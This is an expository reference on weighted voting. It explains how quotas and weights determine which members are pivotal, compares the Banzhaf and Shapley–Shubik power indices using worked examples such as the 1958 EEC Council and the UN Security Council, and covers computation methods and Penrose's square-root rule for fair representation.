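# Setting Voting Weights Fairly: How Weights and Quotas Decide Who Is Pivotal

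## What voting weights do and what their designer must decide

In weighted voting, the members of a body cast different numbers of votes. Shareholders' meetings work this way, usually with one vote per share, and so do the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund and the US Electoral College. People tend to adopt weighted voting when members differ in something that ought to count, such as the population they represent or the capital they have paid in. The designer allocates votes, but members want influence over the outcome, and a member's share of the votes can be very different from its share of the influence.

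### Quota, coalition, pivot

Here, a member is anyone who casts a bundle of votes as a single bloc, such as a state, a delegate or a shareholder. The member's weight is the number of votes in the bundle, and the quota is the total weight a proposal needs to pass. Members vote yes or no, and most of the theory leaves out abstention. The usual notation puts the quota first, so [q; a, b, c] describes three members with weights a, b and c. Any set of members is a coalition, and a coalition wins if its combined weight is at least q. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003), an introduction for non-specialists, avoids the word "coalition" because it sounds like a standing alliance, when it means only the members who happen to be voting yes.

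In the voting system [6; 5, 3, 2], a proposal needs 6 votes to pass, and members A, B and C have 5, 3 and 2 votes. A and B together have 8 votes and can pass a proposal, as can A and C with 7, but B and C have only 5 and cannot. A is a veto member because nothing can pass without it, though it cannot pass anything alone. A member is pivotal when its vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. If only A has voted yes, a yes vote from either B or C is pivotal. B and C are therefore in the same position, although B has 3 votes and C has 2.

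If the quota rises to 8 and the weights stay the same, only A and B together can reach it, so B gains a veto. C still has two votes, but they cannot change the result however the others vote, which makes C a null member. At a quota of 10, all three members have a veto and are equals again. The same weights have produced three different distributions of influence.

Many writers use "dummy" for this reference's "null member", and "critical" or "decisive" for its "pivotal". Weighted rules are only one family of voting rules. Felsenthal and Machover require any decision rule to pass a proposal with unanimous support, defeat one with unanimous opposition, and never let extra support hurt a proposal. Some rules meet all three conditions, but no list of weights with a single quota can reproduce them. One example is the European Union's present Council rule, which counts both states and populations.

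### Two bodies in which votes mislead

Kurz (2018), in *Approximating Power by Weights*, opens with a company that decides by simple majority. Three large shareholders own 35%, 34% and 17%, and many small ones own the remaining 14%. Any two large shareholders can carry a vote, since even the two smallest of the three hold 51% together. One large shareholder backed by every small one has at most 49%. So the holder of 17% has exactly as much influence as the holder of 35%, and the small shareholders have none, however they divide the 14%. Each large shareholder therefore has a third of the power. Kurz adds up the absolute differences between holdings and power and gets about 32.67 percentage points.

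A small change in holdings can also change who is pivotal. Suppose the owner of 17% sells one percentage point to the public. The second and third holders now have 50% between them, which is not a majority, so the small shareholders are no longer null, because any one of them can tip the vote by joining those two.

The best-known case from public life is the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Under Article 148 of the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community*, signed in 1957, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each in decisions by qualified majority, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, needed twelve of the seventeen votes to pass, so the rule was [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1]. Luxembourg could be pivotal only if the other yes votes came to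 exactly 11. This was impossible because all the other weights were even, so Luxembourg was a null member.

Mayer (2018), in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, measures the voting power of the other five members with the Shapley–Shubik index. Suppose the members join a coalition one at a time. A member's index is the share of all possible joining orders in which that member completes a winning coalition. The table compares Mayer's results with the members' shares of the vote. Its last column is for decisions that did not need a Commission proposal, where the treaty also required the support of at least four of the six states.

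| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Power share, Commission proposal | Power share, other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 23.3% | 21.7% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 1.7% |

The three large states had almost exactly the power that their votes suggest. Belgium and the Netherlands picked up what Luxembourg lost.

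Mayer wants to correct the common textbook claim that Luxembourg was powerless from 1958 to 1972. It had some power under the four-state condition, because Germany, France and Italy had twelve votes but were only three states, and Luxembourg could supply the fourth. This happens in 12 of the 720 possible orders, hence the 1.7%. Every state also had a veto during a transition period that lasted until the end of 1965. Mayer gets a 10% share for Luxembourg by assuming that Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg settled their position by majority among themselves and then cast their five votes together. These are fair objections to the claim that Luxembourg had no say in the Council at all, but its own vote still could not matter under the twelve-vote rule alone.

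Kurz and Napel, in *Heuristic and exact solutions to the inverse power index problem*, suggest that nobody seems to have noticed that Luxembourg's vote could never be decisive under the Community's original weights. Mayer, however, wonders whether Luxembourg accepted the weights because it expected to act with its neighbours. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025) credits Brams and Affuso with what was probably the first academic demonstration of the problem, which appeared in 1976, some three years after the Community had replaced the weights.

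### When the members are delegates

In many weighted bodies, the members act for other people. In these two-tier systems, citizens vote in constituencies, each constituency sends a delegate (or several who vote as a bloc), and the delegates cast weighted votes. If a designer could draw constituencies of equal size, every delegate could have one vote and there would be no need to choose weights, as Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2016) remark in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*. But countries do not redraw their borders to suit a voting rule, and when groups differ in size, the designer must decide how to weight their votes, as *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters* (2025) points out.

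Giving each delegate votes in proportion to population, the natural choice, can still leave the delegates' power out of proportion, as the Community's weights did. The same problem arises in parliaments when parties vote as blocs, even if the election has distributed the seats in perfect proportion. Kurz and Napel compare three members under simple majority. If each has a third of the votes, any two of them can win. The same is true if they have 49.9%, 48.1% and 2%, despite the large shift in votes. But if they have 50.1%, 47.9% and 2%, the largest member decides everything alone. A party could gain such a majority by winning one more seat in five hundred.

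Proportional votes can also give citizens unequal influence, even when each delegate's power is proportional to population. A citizen affects the final decision only if their vote swings the constituency and its delegate then swings the assembly, so the citizen's influence is the product of the two chances. The chance of swinging a constituency falls as its population grows, at a rate that depends on how people vote. If they vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance that one vote breaks a tie falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the population. A citizen in a constituency four times as large therefore has half the chance of swinging it. If that constituency's delegate has four times the power, its citizens have twice the influence of those in the smaller constituency.

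The statistician Lionel Penrose worked this out in 1946 with the new United Nations in mind. His conclusion assumes that citizens vote independently. Kurz, Maaser and Napel let delegates choose from a range of policies instead of voting yes or no, and let opinions within a constituency be somewhat similar. A citizen's influence on the delegate is then inversely proportional to the constituency's population, so the delegate's power should be directly proportional to it. Even then, this rule applies to the delegates' power, and it carries over to their votes only in the limit as the number of constituencies grows.

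The bias can also favour small constituencies. In Slovenia, voters elect local councillors, an electoral college in each municipality chooses the municipality's member of the National Council, and the national councillors vote on legislation. *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (2025) multiplies the chances of being pivotal at the three levels and finds that a voter in the small municipality of Velenje has about three times the power of a voter in Ljubljana, the capital. In similar calculations for the United States, voters in populous states usually have more power.

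### What the designer has to settle

The idea that someone should check such things in advance is older than the Community's weights. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, which introduced their index, Shapley and Shubik (1954) warned that the mathematics of a voting system can hide a bias that its designers neither suspected nor intended. They then asked, "Can a consistent criterion for 'fair representation' be found?" Penrose had given part of an answer eight years earlier, but they did not know his work. The question breaks down into several decisions, which this reference covers in the order a designer meets them.

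The designer must first choose a measure of power, because a target such as "a tenth of the influence" means nothing without one. The main rival to the Shapley–Shubik index is the Banzhaf index, a member's chance of being pivotal when all the others vote by tossing coins. The choice hardly matters for the Council of 1958. The Banzhaf index, rescaled to sum to one, gives the large states 23.8% each, Belgium and the Netherlands 14.3% each, and Luxembourg nothing. The choice matters more in a company with one big shareholder and a great many tiny ones, where a holder of 20% has a Shapley–Shubik share close to 25% under simple majority. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the International Monetary Fund, advises against the Shapley–Shubik index for bodies with this structure, citing evidence from Dennis Leech that it understates the largest member's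 real influence.

Then the designer must decide what distribution of power would be fair, which no index can determine. The classic aim is equal influence for every citizen. Another is for the council's votes to come as close as possible, on average, to what a referendum would have decided. If members have contributed money, their power might be proportional to their contributions. Kurz and Napel imagine a research venture in which two partners have each paid a third of the money and three others a ninth each, and all want their influence to match their shares.

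The quota affects both how the members share power and how readily the body can act. With six members there are 64 possible coalitions. Under the Community's quota of 12, only 14 of them could pass a proposal, while under a simple majority of 9 of the 17 votes, 32 could. With the 1958 weights, Luxembourg's Shapley–Shubik share is zero at a quota of 12, but 10% at a quota of 11 and 11.7% at 13. At both of those other quotas, Luxembourg has as much power as Belgium or the Netherlands, with half the votes of either.

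Once the measure, target and quota are chosen, the designer can look for the weights. This is called the inverse problem because it works backwards from the wanted power to the votes. Leech (2002), in *Power indices as an aid to institutional design*, holds the index and the decision rule fixed while choosing the weights. Using the target itself as the weights is unreliable, as the examples above show, and an exact solution may not exist. Different weights often produce the same rule, so the designer has fewer rules to choose from than sets of weights. Kurz's company, for example, could use [6; 4, 3, 3, 1] without changing which coalitions win. For six members, Kurz and Napel count only 1,111 distinct weighted rules, treating rules that differ only in which member holds which position as the same.

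The tests come last, and they should cover what a power index leaves out by design. Such an index is calculated from the voting rules alone, so it doesn't reflect which members usually agree or which are bound to act together, and its figures hold only for the current members and weights. Checking for null members is easy. In a council of six, a designer can write out by hand the 32 coalitions that the other five members can form and look for one that a given member's vote would turn from losing to winning. Luxembourg has no such coalition under the twelve-vote rule.

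## Measuring how often each member is pivotal

The list of coalitions used to identify a null member can also be used to measure the other members' power. A member's Banzhaf index is the share of all possible coalitions of the other members for which it is pivotal. The Shapley–Shubik index uses the same coalitions but gives some of them more weight than others.

### Both indices worked by hand

In a body of $n$ members, let $v(S)$ equal 1 if the coalition $S$ wins and 0 if it loses. Then $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ equals 1 if member $i$ is pivotal for $S$, and 0 if not. The Banzhaf index averages this difference over the $2^{n-1}$ coalitions that leave $i$ out:

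$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

Dividing each member's value by the sum of all members' values gives the normalised index. The Shapley–Shubik index adds up the same differences with unequal weights, where $s$ is the number of members in $S$:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orderings in which the members of $S$, and nobody else, come before $i$.

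In the voting system [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], A has three votes, B, C, D and E have one each, and a simple majority of four votes wins. If the members join a coalition in random order, A is equally likely to be in any of the five places. It is pivotal, meaning that its votes complete a winning coalition, when it joins second, third or fourth, because it has only three votes if it joins first and the other four have already won if it joins last. A's Shapley–Shubik index is therefore 3/5, or 60%. Every ordering has exactly one pivotal member, so the other four split the remaining 40%, with 10% each.

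The other four members can form 16 possible coalitions, and A is pivotal for all but the empty one and the full one, so its Banzhaf index is 14/16. B is pivotal only if the other yes votes total exactly three, which happens when A alone votes yes or when C, D and E do so without A. B and each of the other small members therefore have an index of 2/16. The five members have 14 + 4 × 2 = 22 pivotal positions in total, so the normalised shares are 14/22 (63.6%) for A, which has 42.9% of the votes, and 2/22 (9.1%) for each of the others.

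The two indices differ because the Shapley–Shubik formula gives each coalition of two a thirtieth of the total weight, against a twentieth for each coalition of one or three, and six of A's fourteen pivotal positions are with coalitions of two. Shapley–Shubik does not always give the largest member the smaller share. For [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], Napel (2017) reports in *Voting Power* that the largest member gets 45% under Shapley–Shubik and 44% under normalised Banzhaf.

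### What each index assumes about votes

Shapley and Shubik explained their index with a story, which Straffin quotes in *The Shapley—Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities* (1988). Members who all favour a bill vote in random order, and the one who completes the majority gets the credit for passing it. Shapley and Shubik suggested that the order might better be read as a ranking by enthusiasm, with the keenest supporters first. The pivotal member is then the least enthusiastic of those whose votes the bill needs, and Napel points out that this member is therefore the one who can ask for concessions.

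Straffin (1977), in *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices*, found a way to compare the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices directly. Suppose each member votes yes with a probability drawn at random between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If each member's probability is drawn separately, a member's chance of being pivotal equals its Banzhaf index. If all members share a single draw $p$, the chance equals its Shapley–Shubik index. Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, interpret $p$ as how acceptable the proposal is, with values close to 1 if everybody likes it, close to 0 if it is unreasonable, and around a half if it is controversial.

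The five-member example makes the result easy to check. When everyone votes yes with probability $p$, A is pivotal unless the four others all agree, so its chance of being pivotal is $1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$. At $p = 1/2$ this is 14/16, A's Banzhaf index. Averaged over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1, it is $1 - 1/5 - 1/5 = 3/5$, A's Shapley–Shubik index. In any voting body, each member's chance of being pivotal can be plotted against $p$. Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026), in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules*, note that the curve's height at $p = 1/2$ is the Banzhaf index, and by Straffin's result its average height is the Shapley–Shubik index.

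Leech (1989), in *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions*, showed that the Banzhaf index requires weaker assumptions than Straffin had made. Each member's probability of voting yes must be independent of the others' and average one half, but its distribution can take any form and differ between members. So a body may contain some members who nearly always feel strongly and others who rarely do. The Shapley–Shubik index requires all members to share one probability, drawn from a uniform distribution so that every level of support is equally likely.

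The assumptions imply very different rates of agreement. Any two members vote alike half the time under coin flips and two-thirds of the time under a common random $p$. In a council of 27, one vote in 14 would be unanimous, for or against, under a common random $p$, compared with one in 67 million under coin flips.

The UN Security Council shows how much the choice between coin flips and a common $p$ can matter. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Leaving out abstentions, Napel writes this rule as [39; 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 1, …, 1]. One of the ten elected members is pivotal only if all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes. Under coin flips, this happens in 84 of the 16,384 equally likely coalitions of the other fourteen members. Under a common $p$ it is very unlikely, because a resolution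 popular enough to win over all five permanent members will usually attract more than three of the nine. The permanent members together have 98.1% of the power by the Shapley–Shubik index and 83.5% by the normalised Banzhaf index.

### Influence over the outcome or a share of a prize

The Banzhaf index was invented several times. Penrose published it first, in 1946, using a figure exactly half as large. Shapley and Shubik followed in 1954 with a special case of the value that Shapley had proposed a year earlier for games in which players can make binding agreements. John Banzhaf arrived at Penrose's measure independently in a 1965 law review article, "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work". Douglas Rae (1969) and James Coleman (1971) produced variants of it. Brian Barry dismissed the Banzhaf index as a "gimmick" in 1980 while proposing a measure identical to Penrose's. According to Felsenthal and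 Machover, the politician Luther Martin was a forerunner even earlier than Penrose, because his argument implicitly measured a voter's power by the number of minimal winning coalitions it belonged to, meaning those that would lose if any member left.

Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, argue that forgetting Penrose misled writers who dated the subject from 1954 into treating every index as game theory and thinking that they all measured the same thing. They distinguish two notions of power, and credit Coleman with seeing the difference in 1971. I-power is a member's influence over whether a proposal passes. It involves no bargaining, and the result affects everyone, however they voted. P-power is the share a member can expect of a fixed prize that only the winners divide. It makes sense only if members can strike deals and see whether the others keep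 them, which secret ballots rule out. They regard the Banzhaf index as the right measure of I-power and the Shapley–Shubik index as an attempt to measure P-power, for which nobody has found a fully satisfactory index because the general problem of bargaining among many players is unsolved.

Felsenthal and Machover also support the Banzhaf index with a proof about a measure proposed by Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt. That measure rates a member's power by how close outcomes tend to fall to what the member wants, compared with how close they fall for a null member. The proof shows that it equals the Banzhaf index multiplied by a constant when the members' ideal policies, the proposal and the status quo are placed at random and independently in a perfectly symmetrical space, such as a circle.

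The Shapley–Shubik index can also describe influence when there is no prize. Suppose the members choose a point on a scale, such as a tax rate, and each prefers points closer to its own ideal. Under simple majority, the only point that no other can beat is the ideal of the weighted median member, the one whose votes tip the total past half when the members line up by ideal. If the ideals are independent draws from the same distribution, every line-up is equally likely, and a member's chance of being the median is its Shapley–Shubik index. Kurz, Maaser and Napel based their fairness rule for delegates on this argument. In Felsenthal and Machover's model, the members can instead only accept or reject a random outside proposal. A designer might therefore first ask whether the members will shape proposals or just vote on them.

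### The axiom that separates them

Another way to compare the indices is to list conditions that a measure of power ought to meet and see which measures meet them all. Napel sets out three that both indices satisfy. Power must depend only on members' roles, not their names. A null member must get zero. The third, the transfer property, concerns any two rules for the same members and two new rules made from them. A proposal passes under the first new rule if it passes under both original rules, and under the second if it passes under at least one. A member's power under the two original rules must add up to the same total as its power under the two new ones.

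Pradeep Dubey proved in 1975 that the Shapley–Shubik index is the only one that meets these three conditions and always sums to one. In *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979), Dubey and Shapley showed that the Banzhaf index is the only one that meets the same three conditions when members' power must instead sum to the total number of pivotal positions across all members, divided by $2^{n-1}$.

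The conditions determine each member's power under the rule [6; 5, 3, 2], where a proposal passes if A and B both vote yes or if A and C both vote yes. When a rule requires the votes of two particular members, each of them has an index of 1/2 under both measures, and the third member has 0. When it requires all three, each has 1/3 under Shapley–Shubik but 1/4 under Banzhaf, since a member is pivotal only if both others vote yes. By the transfer property, A's power is the sum of its power under the two-member rules, 1/2 + 1/2, minus its power when all three votes are required. This is 2/3 by Shapley–Shubik and 3/4 by Banzhaf. B and C each get 1/2 + 0 − 1/3 = 1/6 by Shapley–Shubik and 1/2 + 0 − 1/4 = 1/4 by Banzhaf.

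The transfer property is hard to justify as a requirement for a fair measure. *Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices revisited* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2001) restates it more clearly and offers a weaker alternative. Felsenthal and Machover think that the Banzhaf index's probabilistic meaning already justifies it, so the axioms add nothing to its case, but that the axioms are the only good argument for the Shapley–Shubik index. They reject the random orderings as a realistic account of how coalitions form, citing Shapley and Shubik's own remark that the scheme was "just a convenient conceptual device".

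### Why the absolute value matters

Suppose five members have one vote each. If three votes are enough, each member is pivotal for 6 of the 16 coalitions of the others, or 37.5%. If the rule requires unanimity, each is pivotal for only one, or 6.25%. The normalised Banzhaf index and the Shapley–Shubik index must each add up to 100% across members, so both give every member 20% under either rule and don't reflect everyone's loss of influence over the outcome.

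If every member votes by coin flip, the absolute Banzhaf value also gives the probability that the decision matches a member's vote, which is one half plus half the member's value. For the five equal members, this probability is 68.75% when three votes are enough and about 53% under unanimity. A null member agrees with the outcome half the time by luck. The normalised value loses this interpretation, which is why Napel advises care in using it.

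Using the normalised Banzhaf index where the absolute one was needed has caused at least one public dispute. Garrett and Tsebelis, who opposed the use of power indices for the European Union, questioned why four Mediterranean governments in its fifteen-member Council would ever form a bloc, since their normalised shares added up to about 0.32 if they voted separately but would fall to 0.247 if they voted together. Felsenthal and Machover replied that the bloc's absolute influence would be 0.355, compared with a sum of 0.325 for the four separately. They added that this sum is not the four governments' joint influence, because several of them can be pivotal in the same vote. They argued that a prospective partner should look at the bloc's absolute influence and has little reason to mind if others gain influence as well.

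Coleman refined the absolute measure by separating the power to block from the power to get things done. The first is how often a member is pivotal among proposals that pass, and the second is how often it is pivotal among those that fail. On the Security Council, only 848 of the 32,768 possible coalitions win. A permanent member could block every proposal that passes, but switching its vote would pass only 2.7% of those that fail. Its Banzhaf index of 5.2% combines these two figures.

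### Which index to use for a design

The table compares the indices for three bodies. The company has 100 votes and a quota of 51, with one holder of 20 votes and 80 holders of one vote each.

| Body and member | Votes | Absolute Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1]: A | 3 of 7 | 87.5% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1]: each other member | 1 of 7 | 12.5% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
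| Company: large holder | 20 of 100 | 97.4% | 62.4% | 24.7% |
| Company: each small holder | 1 of 100 | 0.73% | 0.47% | 0.94% |
| Security Council: each permanent member | 7 of 45 | 5.2% | 16.7% | 19.6% |
| Security Council: each elected member | 1 of 45 | 0.51% | 1.65% | 0.19% |

The gap is by far the largest for the company. If the 80 small holders toss coins, the number voting yes is nearly always between 31 and 50, the range in which the large holder decides. If they instead share a random probability $p$ of voting yes, any number of yes votes from 0 to 80 is equally likely, so the large holder decides in only 20 of 81 cases. Which result is closer to the truth depends on whether small shareholders divide almost evenly, which would have to be checked against voting records.

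The Banzhaf index is the natural choice if members vote yes or no on public matters that somebody else has drafted. It assumes less about how members vote, and its absolute values show whether a rule leaves everyone with little influence. The Shapley–Shubik index is the better choice if members negotiate over the content of proposals, or if their opinions tend to move together. It also needs no rescaling for a target such as "a tenth of the power". For dividing a budget, Napel thinks another measure, the nucleolus, has the better foundation in bargaining theory. The index also has to match the fairness target, because the square-root rule follows from coin-flip voting and the linear Shapley rule follows from the median argument.

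Petróczy and Csató choose Shapley–Shubik for the Council of the European Union because support from some governments makes support from others more likely. Their choice is reasonable, but a common $p$ makes every pair of governments equally likely to vote together, so the index cannot represent lasting camps. Kovács and colleagues calculate both indices for the same body, which seems safer when neither set of assumptions clearly fits. If the weights come close to the target under both, the designer does not need to choose between the indices.

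When one list of weights and one quota define the rule, the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices always rank members in the same order, and a member with more votes never has less power under either. Some other indices can give the member with more votes less power. For [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15], the Holler–Packel index, which counts only minimal winning coalitions, gives the member with 20 votes 13.3% of the power and each member with 15 votes 20%. When a rule combines several conditions, even Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik can rank members differently, as Kovács and colleagues found in their study of an enlarged European Union.

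### Computing the indices for real bodies

For a small council, a computer can check every coalition. If the council has $n$ members, the binary numbers from 0 to $2^n - 1$ list all the coalitions, with a 1 for each member voting yes. A council of 27 has about 134 million coalitions, which is manageable, but each new member doubles the number. *Generating functions partitioning algorithm for computing power indices in weighted voting games* (2010) reports that Klinz and Woeginger found an exact method whose work grows roughly with $2^{n/2}$. With this method, a body of 50 takes about as many steps as checking every coalition in a body somewhat larger than 25. Even this method is far too slow for the International Monetary Fund, which had 188 members in 2016 and therefore about $4 \times 10^{56}$ coalitions.

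Larger bodies become manageable because the calculation only needs to know how many coalitions have each total weight, not which members are in them. A generating function does the counting. Write $(1 + x^w)$ for each member with weight $w$ and multiply out, and the coefficient of $x^k$ is the number of coalitions with exactly $k$ votes. In the five-member example, the members other than A give

$$(1+x)^4 = 1 + 4x + 6x^2 + 4x^3 + x^4$$

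A is pivotal when the others have one, two or three votes, which can happen in 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 ways. The members other than B give $(1+x^3)(1+x)^3$, whose coefficient of $x^3$ is 2, as before. The Shapley–Shubik index needs a second variable to record how many members each coalition has. Mann and Shapley used this method in 1962 to calculate the power of the states in the US Electoral College. It works best when many members have equal weights or few different totals are possible, a condition that *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* (2008) makes precise.

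When nearly every total is possible, it is simpler to use a table of how many coalitions have each total. This method, called dynamic programming, starts with one coalition of weight zero and adds the members one at a time. Adding a member of weight $w$ increases the entry for $x$ votes by the old entry for $x - w$ votes. For the example, the entries for 0 to 7 votes are 1, 4, 6, 5, 5, 6, 4 and 1. One can then remove a member by subtraction instead of rebuilding the table. Removing B changes the first four entries to 1, 3, 3 and 2, and the entry for 3 votes, which is 2, is B's count of pivotal positions.

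Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, used such tables to obtain the first exact indices he knew of for all 188 governors. At the Fund's 85% quota, he saved time by building the table down from the full total instead of up from zero. He did the arithmetic modulo three large primes because the counts are too long for a computer's ordinary number formats. On a machine with 8 GB of memory, computing all members' Banzhaf indices took less than three seconds, and their Shapley–Shubik indices took less than seven minutes. For an imaginary Fund with 1,000 members, he estimated eight minutes for Banzhaf and four days for Shapley–Shubik. The choice of index matters for the Fund, because with the 2016 weights the absolute differences between members' normalised Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik shares add up to 52 percentage points at the 85% quota and 32 points under simple majority.

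For $n$ members and a quota of $q$, earlier methods needed on the order of $nq$ steps to compute all members' Banzhaf indices and $n^2q$ for Shapley–Shubik. In *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, Kakimura and Terai (2025) reduce these to the order of $n + q\log q$ and $nq\log q$ by multiplying the polynomials with the fast Fourier transform, a standard shortcut for such products. For 200 members and a quota of one million, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of 200 million for Banzhaf, and 4 billion instead of 40 billion for Shapley–Shubik, ignoring constant factors and the extra work of handling very long numbers.

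Kurz's method can handle rules with more than one condition, but each extra condition adds a dimension to the table and multiplies its size. Kovács and colleagues, whose Council rule counts both states and populations, use a binary decision diagram instead. The diagram branches on each member's vote in turn and merges two branches as soon as the remaining votes would have the same effect on both. Their Python package, power-bdd, implements an algorithm that Stefan Bolus published in 2011.

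If an approximate answer will do, sampling works for almost any rule. The designer draws random coalitions, or random orderings for Shapley–Shubik, and records how often each member is pivotal. Mann and Shapley did this for the Electoral College in 1960, before they had the exact method. With a million independent draws, the standard error of any member's index is at most 0.05 percentage points. That is accurate enough for large members, but the relative error is larger for tiny ones. A member with a true chance of 0.01% would be pivotal in about 100 of the million draws, give or take 10, so its estimate could easily be 10% too high or too low.

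Exact computation is nevertheless hard in theory. Prasad and Kelly proved in 1990 that computing the Banzhaf index is #P-complete, and Deng and Papadimitriou proved the same for Shapley–Shubik in 1994. Both are therefore among the hardest problems of counting solutions, and nobody knows a method for them that stays fast as the input grows. Checking for null members is easy in a council of six but NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every case. Approximating the Shapley–Shubik index to within a constant factor is also intractable unless P = NP, because the approximation would have to distinguish a null member from one with very little power. Sampling does not contradict this, since it only keeps the error small in percentage points.

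Exact calculation is hard only when the weights have very many digits, because the tables grow with the size of the quota. Councils and funds seldom have such weights, so exact values for a few hundred members are now routine. Searching by computer for suitable weights is still slow, because the index has to be recalculated at every step. Deciding whether adding a limited number of new members from a given list can raise or lower an existing member's Banzhaf index is a problem of this type, and *NPPP-Completeness of Control by Adding Players to Change the Penrose–Banzhaf Power Index* (Kaczmarek and Rothe, 2024) proves that it is harder in theory than computing an index. In practice, the Banzhaf index is faster to recalculate for large bodies. Kurz could recalculate it for the Fund at 1,001 different quotas in about 50 minutes, at three seconds each, while Shapley–Shubik, at seven minutes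 each, would take nearly five days.

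## Setting the target: an equal say for every citizen

In a two-tier system, the usual target is equal influence for every citizen, wherever they live. In *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2012) start from the US Supreme Court's requirement in *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964) that each citizen have "an equally effective voice in the election". They find this wording vague and make it precise by requiring that every citizen have the same chance of deciding the final outcome.

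A citizen is less likely to swing the vote in a larger constituency, so its delegate needs more power. How much more depends on what the designer assumes about citizens' opinions.

The designer must also choose whom to count. Penrose counted the people on each nation's voting list, while European politicians arguing over the Council have nearly always used total population. Let $n$ be the number of people counted, and suppose they all vote.

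### The square-root rule

Suppose that citizens vote yes or no, and that each of them in effect tosses a coin. In a constituency with an odd number of citizens, $n = 2k + 1$, one citizen decides the vote only if the other $2k$ split evenly. They can vote in $2^{2k}$ equally likely ways, and $\binom{2k}{k}$ of these are even splits, so the citizen's chance is

$$P = \frac{1}{2^{2k}}\binom{2k}{k}$$

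With three citizens this is 1/2, and with five it is 3/8. For large numbers, Stirling's formula replaces $k!$ with $\sqrt{2\pi k}\,(k/e)^k$. Nearly everything then cancels, leaving $1/\sqrt{\pi k}$, and because $k$ is about half of $n$,

$$P \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

For 101 citizens, the approximation gives 7.94%, and the true value is 7.96%. A citizen has one chance in 1,253 of deciding the vote in a constituency of one million, and half that chance, one in 2,507, in a constituency of four million.

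A delegate who follows the majority at home also votes like a coin toss, because a crowd of coin-tossers is equally likely to come down on either side. If the constituencies vote independently of each other, the delegate's chance of being pivotal is therefore its Banzhaf index, $\beta_i$. How close the vote is at home has no bearing on how the other delegates vote, so the two chances multiply, and a citizen of constituency $i$ has influence

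$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n_i}}\;\beta_i$$

Citizens have the same say everywhere if $\beta_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{n_i}$ (the square-root rule). So the delegate of four million people needs twice the power of the delegate of one million, not four times.

Suppose a council has five delegates, two from constituencies of four million citizens and three from constituencies of one million. Each delegate has one vote per million citizens, and a simple majority is 6 of the 11 votes, written [6; 4, 4, 1, 1, 1]. A delegate from a large constituency is pivotal for 8 of the 16 coalitions that the other four can form, and one from a small constituency is pivotal for 4. The large constituencies' delegates have four times as many votes as the others but only twice the power, as the square-root rule requires, so every citizen has the same one in 5,013 chance of deciding the outcome. If the quota rises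 to 7, a delegate from a large constituency is still pivotal for 8 coalitions, but one from a small constituency is pivotal for only 2. Power is then proportional to population, and citizens of the small constituencies have a one in 10,027 chance of deciding the outcome, half that of everyone else.

*Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) quotes Penrose's 1946 recommendation that each nation's power in a world assembly be proportional to the square root of its number of voters. Banzhaf in effect proved the same thing in 1966 without stating it as a rule. Penrose's rule concerns power, but people often apply it to the votes themselves. This works in the small council because [4; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1] has the same winning coalitions as [6; 4, 4, 1, 1, 1]. In general, it is no more reliable than any other guess that power will be proportional to votes.

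### Why coin tosses matter so much

The square-root rule assumes that each citizen is equally likely to vote yes or no and that citizens vote independently. Penrose defended both assumptions in 1952. He admitted that random voting did not fit the facts as people usually understood them, but argued that voting is more random than the voter thinks, because nobody can easily foresee what an elected representative will have to decide.

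Kirsch (2007), in *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond*, gives a better argument for the even odds. He assumes that voters are rational and that the proposals are random. If a proposal and its exact opposite are equally likely to come up, then anyone who would vote yes to one and no to the other votes yes half the time. But this doesn't show that citizens vote independently, because a whole constituency could vote the same way on every proposal and each citizen would still vote yes half the time.

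Independence also has consequences that anyone can check. In a constituency of a million coin-tossers, 95% of votes would end within about 0.1 percentage points of an even split. If instead all the citizens share one random probability of voting yes, as council members do in Straffin's derivation of the Shapley–Shubik index, every possible number of yes votes among the other $n - 1$ citizens is equally likely, so the chance of an even split is exactly $1/n$. In a constituency of one million, that chance falls from one in 1,253 to one in a million.

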